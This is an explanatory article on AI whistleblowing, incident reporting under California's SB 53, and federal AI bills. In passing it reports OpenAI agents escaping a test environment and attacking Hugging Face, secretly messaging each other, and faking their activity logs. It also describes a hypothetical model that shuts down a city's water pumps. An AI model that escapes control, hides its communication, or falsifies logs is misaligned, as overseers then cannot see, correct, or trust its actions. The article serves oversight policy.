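# Reporting AI safety problems to regulators and helping to write AI law: whistleblowing, incident reports, industry input and regulatory capture

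## What AI developers and their staff are being asked to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, work through scientific problems and operate a computer with little supervision. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and what has gone wrong with them, which makes the companies hard to regulate from outside. Since 2024, employees, legislators and campaigners have pressed for staff and companies to report safety problems to government. The companies have also asked to help write the law.

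California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had revenue of more than $500 million the year before, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies.

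### What the company sees and the government does not

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and can run those tests on a version without the usual safeguards. These tests can show what the model could do if it stopped refusing, while an outsider using the public product mostly learns what it refuses to do. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so problems can start months before any customer could notice.

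Near misses are events that did no harm but could have. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the model had stopped one step earlier, the only record would probably have been in OpenAI's own logs.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed to the public in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the companies did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. These scores predate SB 53 and measure only public disclosure, and companies may tell officials more in private. They are therefore weak evidence of how big the gap is today, but better evidence of what companies disclose voluntarily.

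Oversight also depends on money and people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, has an appropriation of $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Trahan wants to raise that to $100 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, accepts that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. Experts also take jobs in both government and industry. One of the report's contributors now works for the California office that receives incident reports, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

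Still, the companies know more about only some things, and their advantage is greatest for tests before release and events on their own machines. Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harms from a technology already in use, and that developers on their own do not fully understand their models' risks.

### Four ways to pass the knowledge on

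People tend to use "reporting" for several different activities and to group advice on legislation with them. The people who report or advise differ a good deal, as do their motives.

| | Who speaks | To whom | Duty or choice | What the speaker may want or fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | An insider, without the company's authority | Someone who can act on it, such as a regulator | Nearly always choice | Fears for job, shares and career; may have a grievance or hope for a reward |
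| Incident reporting | The company | A government office | Duty for listed events, otherwise choice | Wants to avoid fines and bad press, so has reason to call an event minor |
| Confidential no-blame reporting | Anyone involved, including whoever made the mistake | A neutral body with no power to punish | Usually choice | Wants protection from blame |
| Industry input | The company, through lobbyists, lawyers and policy staff | Legislators and officials | Choice | Wants cheap compliance, and perhaps rules that weigh more on rivals |

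In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a California developer tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. In a simulation, the model gets into the software that controls a city's water supply and shuts down the pumps without human help. Her manager thinks the simulation was too easy and wants to go ahead with the launch in three weeks.

If she takes the result to California's attorney general without permission, she is whistleblowing. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and the loss of shares. Whether she is protected depends on the law's personal scope (the people it covers) and its material scope (the subjects a report may be about). Usually she must also have a reasonable belief in what she reports. If she had good grounds for that belief, she keeps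 her protection even if the manager turns out to be right about the simulation. Disliking the manager or wanting the credit would not make the test result false.

Incident reporting would mean that the company itself tells the state, and here the duty is narrower than one might guess. SB 53 obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services. By Kodama and Chen's account, that means one of these:

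- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) gives the statute's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The engineer's model might well pose such a risk. But a bad result in a planned test, with nobody hurt, probably isn't an incident under any of the four headings, so it would not trigger the 15-day deadline for an incident report.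 The finding could still appear in the summary of risks from in-house use that large developers send the state every three months, or in the report the company publishes at launch.

Suppose instead that a colleague had left a working password in the simulation, and the model used it to reach a real machine before someone cut the connection. The colleague will be reluctant to tell his boss, let alone the attorney general. He might tell a neutral body that takes accounts in confidence, removes the names and warns other developers about the mistake. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator, works roughly like this. SB 53 provides some of this confidentiality. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it exempts incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. But the reports still go to the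 state, whose attorney general can seek fines against the company. A no-blame scheme is also a poor tool for stopping a launch that is three weeks away, since its purpose is to spread lessons.

Some months later, a legislator drafting a bill on testing before release asks the company for advice. Its policy staff could cite the water-supply test as a reason to make such tests compulsory, or as proof that simulations mislead and that a testing rule would be premature. The legislator has no copy of the test and can't easily tell which reading is honest. The company's advice is a form of industry input, which is any part that regulated companies play in making the rules, from public comments to lobbying and drafting text. Such input offers real expertise, but it also reflects the companies' interests. If the industry's own action steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the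 industry's, the result is regulatory capture.

Of these channels, only whistleblowing can get the engineer's result to someone with the power to act when her managers would rather keep it quiet. That is a strong reason to protect whistleblowing, and it is why the protection has to work even when an employer objects.

### Managers, journalists and resignations

The engineer had already told her manager, and that conversation may count as a protected disclosure under SB 53, even though telling a manager is part of her job and not usually called whistleblowing. The law protects certain employees who report to a person with authority over them, as well as those who go to the attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

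Leaking to the press is riskier. Journalists can embarrass a company but can't order it to delay a launch, and SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include them. A leak may also reveal a method of attack to people who want to use it. But publicity sometimes works where official channels have failed, and regulators can learn about a problem from press coverage.

An employee who resigns in protest sends a signal but loses access to the evidence. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a present or former employee promises not to criticise the company, may also limit what they can say afterwards. Some former staff do speak publicly. For example, the journalist Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in model releases. A regulator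 can weigh that as expert opinion, but a protected report would ideally supply something to investigate, such as a test result.

### Who is asking for what

The best-known demand from staff is the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for freedom to raise safety concerns.

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, back the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), it would protect current and former staff who disclose a violation of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026 the two senators proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

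In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have focused on the companies. Their FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and publish risk plans, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued for the bill by citing an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that same week.

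Whistleblower groups mostly back the Senate text. Twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, signed a letter supporting it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the text the strongest proposal so far but find three significant gaps. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, has since argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that recent firings at OpenAI are evidence against leaving the companies to supervise themselves.

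The companies say they want rules too. Anthropic publicly endorsed the final version of SB 53 and, according to Brookings, commented that the requirements largely matched what it already did. OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law but stressed the need for a single federal standard. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own systems could endanger humanity while seeking to influence how governments control them, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain. A company gives up little by endorsing a rule it already follows, and the rule may burden a less careful competitor much more, but that doesn't make it a bad rule.

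### State, federal and European law

In the United States, the states have moved first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. States can do this unless federal law displaces theirs, which lawyers call pre-emption. (California has done the same thing one level down: SB 53 overrides city and county rules from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

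Congress has not enacted a frontier AI safety law, and there is no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that they mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety.

Several attempts to block state AI laws have failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported. But an executive order doesn't repeal state statutes, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more.

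The current proposal, the Great American AI Act, is narrower. Obernolte and Trahan published it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but states could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. Trahan's office says the draft would make SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts national standards, with state attorneys general sharing enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that pre-emption would most affect those same three laws. Both descriptions can be right, because the draft could replace the state laws with similar federal duties.

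The draft protects staff who report violations of federal AI laws, but it lacks SB 53's requirements that companies notify employees of their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's view that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and would also set a uniform national standard, went to committee in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

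The EU AI Act, which Congress can't pre-empt, also applies to any company that deploys a sufficiently large model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other means.

The engineer in California works for a company that must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and she can write to that office herself through its online whistleblower tool. But the EU's Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and hers presumably does not. Kodama and Chen say this protection covers AI Act matters from August 2026. If her company signed the Code, it has promised not to retaliate against her. For any other protection, she has to rely on American law.

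## The argument for letting AI staff report safety problems

Sympathy for the engineer with the water-supply test is not a good enough reason to pass a law. The argument for protecting her has five premises:

1. Staff at AI companies learn of dangers before outsiders do.
2. They cannot now report those dangers safely.
3. Internal channels fail when a warning conflicts with the company's interests.
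4. A regulator could act on what it hears.
5. The gains from such reports exceed the costs.

Someone who trusts companies to correct their own mistakes will reject the third premise. Those who think officials would not understand the engineer's report will reject the fourth, and may want to hire better officials first. Extensive records support the second premise, while the fifth depends heavily on guesswork.

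### Staff learn of dangers first

OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its AI agents in May 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but the public did not hear of the agents' attack on Hugging Face until July. By then some 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. For roughly two months, only people at OpenAI could have raised the alarm, and they may not have understood what they were seeing because the agents faked parts of their activity logs.

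Older cases from other industries also support the argument, though less strongly than they seem to. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that at least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed. But most people use the word "whistleblower" only for insiders, so a list of whistleblowers would include few outsiders anyway.

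Outsiders do sometimes discover problems that a company has kept to itself. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, as Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). The contract also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the contract after signing, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Equity often made up most of an OpenAI employee's expected earnings.

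The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. In an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could not simply publish a test result, for example.

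Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of documents that showed how OpenAI applied the pressure. In two cases, the company gave people seven days to accept a long and complex contract, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused and took legal advice, the company switched to threatening to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. This would have left him with shares he couldn't sell, though OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

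OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. But his signature was on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision went back to 2019. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for a competitor, Anthropic, and a signature doesn't prove that Altman read every clause. Departing staff faced the same threat to their savings whether or not executives knew about it, and most of them signed.

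OpenAI gave way six days after the first report. It told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released a majority of them from the promise not to criticise the company. The exceptions, according to the statement that NBC Los Angeles carried, were people whose agreements bound both sides. If OpenAI has kept its word, Kokotajlo lost no equity, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. The company changed its position mainly because of press coverage, and the law played little part.

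### The Right to Warn letter and the securities complaint

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI staff. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person still at an AI company who signed by name.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to tell governments. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

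- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

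Companies were most likely to object to the last of these, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should try it before going public.

There are good reasons for confidentiality. Staff know how their company trains its models, which a competitor would pay to learn, and which tricks get past the safeguards, which a terrorist could use. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study of how individuals can hold AI companies to account, treats intellectual property as a barrier that often hides crucial information. The reasons for confidentiality count much more against leaking to the press than against reporting confidentially to a regulator. The engineer can tell the attorney general that the model shut down the pumps and leave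 out the method of attack. Hackers break into government offices, and officials leave for jobs in industry, so she would be wise to keep the most sensitive details out of a first report.

The dispute reached a regulator that summer. One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Their lawyers' press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's contracts:

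- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. They also wanted OpenAI to tell past and present staff about the violations and about their right to report, and to correct its "culture of secrecy".

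These are one side's allegations, but if the second is accurate, an OpenAI engineer would have needed the company's permission to report it. People worried about AI safety went to the SEC, a financial regulator, because securities rules already forbid contracts that get in the way of reports to the SEC, and no equivalent rule covered AI safety.

Grassley (2024) followed up with a letter asking Altman how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. A low number could mean that staff had nothing to report, or that they thought it unwise to ask.

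### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. She had told coworkers she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues say she had also raised concerns about child safety.

According to Futurism's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI said that Beiermeister had sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

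Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. They are right, but nobody outside the company can rule out OpenAI's version either. The timing fits both accounts. An employer that wants to get rid of a critic will look for another reason to fire her, and critics sometimes do commit misconduct. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI retaliates. It is better evidence of the risks an employee takes by objecting to a launch, including a damaging public accusation that may take years to disprove. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons, the Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would at least give someone in that position a claim to reinstatement, back pay and damages if she could show that the company had punished her for a protected disclosure.

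Employers have the opposite fear, that someone facing dismissal for real misconduct will file a safety report as a shield. Some surely will. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, and they tried to correct for whistleblowers' tendency to present their motives as noble. But they sampled only successful reports, which leaves out the frivolous ones. A better answer is that a law can protect people from retaliation for a report without excusing their other conduct. If OpenAI can prove misconduct, it should be able to dismiss the person whatever they have reported. Investigators can also check a test log without determining why someone sent it.

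In Beri and Baker's sample, employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of cases, and 43 to 57% of the whistleblowers damaged their career prospects. The ranges reflect missing information. Retaliation helps make a case famous, so the rate among all whistleblowers may well be lower, but even half that rate would deter many people with financial commitments such as a mortgage.

### What 1,134 signatures show

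By 2026, far more staff were speaking openly. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, if that became necessary. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a higher total in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

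The growing share of AI staff who sign their names looks like evidence that they are no longer afraid to speak. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied a first-day list of signatories on which 867 people, about three-quarters of the total, gave their names and 267 were anonymous.

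But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Employees of the two companies needed little courage to sign alongside their chief scientists and with their employers' support. The signatories also warned only in general terms that AI might start to improve faster than people could understand or control. They disclosed nothing about any particular model, so a regulator would have nothing to investigate. Still, 267 people withheld their names. Some may just dislike publicity, and others may have worked at Meta, whose chief executive attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" on the day his chief scientist signed.

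Jacob Coxon went further than the signatories. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and his post about the danger of human extinction had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower, but Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared what competition would lead the company to do later, which is an opinion about the industry. Giving up unvested shares was a real sacrifice, but it is quite different from losing vested equity for refusing to keep quiet.

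Staff can now say in public that AI might kill everyone, at least at some companies. A much better test of whether they can speak safely would be an employee who names a model, describes a safety test it failed and contradicts the company's public statements. If several people did that and still had their jobs a year later, it would be strong evidence that staff can speak safely.

### When internal channels fail

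Companies have some reason to listen to their own engineers, because a disaster would hurt the company too and a manager can fix a problem faster than any agency could. Some have made written promises to staff who raise concerns. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for its speak-up culture, after the company promised protection from retaliation and reporting channels that staff can use anonymously. The score is based on that written promise and doesn't show how Microsoft treats an engineer who reports a problem shortly before a launch.

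OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 suggests how commercial pressure might override a company's safety staff. Grassley's letter recounts a *Washington Post* report in which several employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests to meet a launch date it had set itself. The company had teams devoted to catastrophic risks and people who knew about the rush, and it launched anyway. This account is second-hand, and no catastrophe followed. But a deadline is an ordinary conflict of interest, and if it is enough to override the safety staff, a competitor's launch will be too.

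Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organisation, but more than 80% of final reports went outside it. Many people apparently went outside after managers had failed them. But the sample leaves out problems that managers quietly fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how often internal channels work. At OpenAI, Kwon said that the company's own team had caught the equity clause in its exit contracts about a month before the scandal. By his account, the internal process worked, but five years late.

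OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack was also mixed. The company disclosed the attack although no rule required it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and it let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. But it limited them to an 18-day period starting on June 26, although it had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. A company can be quite open about its model's behaviour and still avoid questions about its managers' actions that an employee who took part in the response could answer.

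Protecting an employee who reports to the attorney general might make staff less candid inside the company. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they think a colleague could forward their messages. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, describes how staff already censor themselves, because objecting is awkward when everyone gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value, and because they worry about breaching their contracts. It suggests anonymous reporting, private interviews, clearer explanations of what confidentiality agreements cover, and stronger whistleblower protection, among other remedies. Protection could therefore help staff who fear their managers to speak up, while making those who fear their colleagues more guarded. The loss of candour should be smaller if the law covers only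 serious dangers, because it would then not protect someone who forwarded an argument about an ordinary bug.

### What a regulator could do with a report

This is currently the weakest part of the argument in the United States. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. Amodei has proposed a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could test models and halt a dangerous release. For now, the engineer's best hope is a state attorney general who can investigate and seek fines.

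Agencies may also lack the expertise to judge what they hear. The annual budget of CAISI, the federal evaluation office, is tiny compared with what an AI company can spend on staff. An official who receives the water-supply test will probably not know whether the simulation was realistic.

But investigators can use a tip without knowing as much as the company does. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Without inside help, his staff can ask OpenAI for its relevant safety records and hope the company takes a broad view of what is relevant. A tip would let them ask for a specific test from a specific date, and for the messages in which managers discussed it. They could then pay an independent expert to interpret the results.

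Expertise matters more for sorting reports. Beri and Baker recommend enough staff and money for what they call "tip-sifting", partly because an office that handles reports well attracts more of them. An office that handles them badly presumably attracts fewer. Engineers at frontier companies know each other, and if one of them risks her career to send a report that nobody understands, the others will hear about it.

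### False alarms and what they cost

Suppose 50 researchers each report a different danger, and each correctly estimates a 2% chance of disaster. On average, one of the 50 dangers would lead to disaster. Officials who come to see the reports as false alarms may stop paying attention before they get to that one.

It can still be worth looking into every report. At SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, a 2% chance of disaster is an expected loss of $20 million, before counting any deaths. If an inquiry had a 1-in-100 chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen, it would be worth $200,000. Most first inquiries, which involve reading some logs and interviewing a few people, should cost less than that.

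Stopping the launch is harder to justify. If a delay would cost the company $100 million, avoiding an expected loss of $20 million would not be worth it, even if the delay were certain to prevent the disaster. The officials would need better evidence, or a potential loss much larger than $1 billion. So it makes sense to set a low bar for reporting a danger and a higher one for acting on the report.

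The calculation depends on the 2% estimate, and people are bad at telling 2% from 0.2%. At 0.2%, the same inquiry is worth $20,000, which might not cover the expert's fee. The reports are also not really independent, because engineers at the same company share assumptions and may all make the same mistake.

The law also handles small probabilities poorly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how to make a government-led AI project safe, points out that experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a "substantial and specific danger", a standard phrase in American whistleblower law, may be hard to prove. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover the researcher with the 2% estimate, but it would also cover nearly every worried employee in the industry, so a small agency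 would have noticeably more reports to handle.

Confidential reports to a regulator probably do more good than harm, because a mistaken warning wastes some staff time while a correct one could save many lives. The case for public disclosure is weaker, because nobody can take back a published secret if the warning turns out to be wrong.

### When an employee may speak and when she must

A law can protect people who report without telling anyone that they ought to. For an answer to the moral question, many engineers learn the conditions of the American philosopher Richard De George, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. De George held that staff of a large company may go public about an unsafe product if:

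1. the harm that the product will do is "serious and considerable"
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns
3. they have got no satisfaction there and have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong
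5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Another philosopher, Michael Davis, thought this fitted real whistleblowers badly. It requires them to make heavy sacrifices for other people, and it assumes that there is still a harm to prevent and that speaking out works, which it often doesn't. Davis's test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and who testified to the presidential commission after the shuttle had exploded, when it was too late to save the crew.

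Davis based the duty on complicity instead. In his view, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work, to the public or a suitable representative of it, if two things are true and she has good grounds to believe them: her organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. On this account, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have made him a party to a false record. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and the famous cases.

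Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a disaster at 2%. De George wrote about harm that a product "will" do, and her model will most likely do none, so it doesn't meet his first condition if that is read literally. That reading is surely too strict, since nobody would apply it to an airliner with a 1-in-50 chance of crashing. If serious risks count, and her managers and the board have turned her down, then under his conditions she may go public but has no duty to. Her logs might be enough to convince an impartial observer that the model can shut down a city's water pumps, but not that the chance of disaster is 2% or that 2% is too high. She also can't have strong evidence that publicity will prevent a disaster, because the disaster probably won't happen anyway.

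For Davis, the company's conduct matters more than the probability of disaster. If the company relies on her work to tell the state that its tests found nothing serious, it is already deceiving the public, whatever happens to the pumps, and she must speak. If it reports her result honestly and argues that 2% is acceptable, her duty depends on whether it is seriously wrong to expose people to such a risk without their agreement. Many people would say it is. A colleague in payroll who overheard the figure might well feel a duty to speak, but on this view he would probably not have one.

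De George's conditions are for going public. A confidential report to a regulator does the company less damage, so it should need less justification. His third condition, that an employee try every internal channel first, would make a particularly bad legal requirement. Waiting for a board that meets every few months could easily use up the three weeks before a launch, and the employee would have told each of her managers that she was about to report them.

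## What counts as a protected report

A whistleblower law has to specify who may report, what they may report, how sure they must be, whom they may tell, and what they can claim if their employer punishes them. Someone who fails any of the first four requirements can't claim anything under that law, even if the report was accurate, so two colleagues could send the same test result to the same official and only one of them might be protected.

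In California, the engineer with the water-supply test can rely on SB 53 and an older, more general labour law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give her broader rights in most respects, but it has not become law.

### Dangers that a covered employee may report

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Critical safety incidents are the serious events that developers must report to the state. The law protects covered employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, but it protects other staff only when they report breaches of the law.

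The engineer almost certainly qualifies, because she tests models for dangerous abilities. It is less clear who else does. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of information security staff. The whistleblower sections count a theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property as a critical safety incident, so anyone who guards the company's data is in some sense responsible for preventing one. On a narrower reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is right, probably in a case brought by someone who has already lost their job.

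A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk has several parts, and a risk has to meet all of them:

- It is foreseeable and material, and the company's model would contribute materially to the harm.
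- The harm is either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion.
- All of that harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

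A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage to property. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily get from another source. But the whistleblower sections apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The engineer's model broke into the pump software without human help, which fits the part about cyberattacks. Whether a shutdown would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people depends on how long the hospitals could manage without water and how fast the city could restart the pumps, which a software engineer may not know. She doesn't have to prove it would, but she needs some reason to believe it. The Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high and hard-to-calculate threshold will discourage people from reporting at all.

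Small changes to the facts can also take a danger outside the definition. If a human hacker had told the model to attack the pumps and supervised each step, the risk would probably not be "catastrophic", however many people it might kill. A model that threatens hundreds of people in separate incidents would probably fall outside the definition too. It is hard to see why an engineer should be free to report one of these dangers but not the others.

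### Breaches of the law that anyone on staff may report

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 later made it much more useful to AI staff by giving their employers new legal duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has breached any of these duties can report it to a government agency and be protected under section 1102.5.

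The colleague in payroll who overheard that the engineer put the chance of a disaster at 2% probably isn't a covered employee, so SB 53 wouldn't protect him if he reported the danger. But if he saw an email in which managers agreed to tell the state that their tests had found nothing serious, he could report that as a false statement. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but he needs only reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law.

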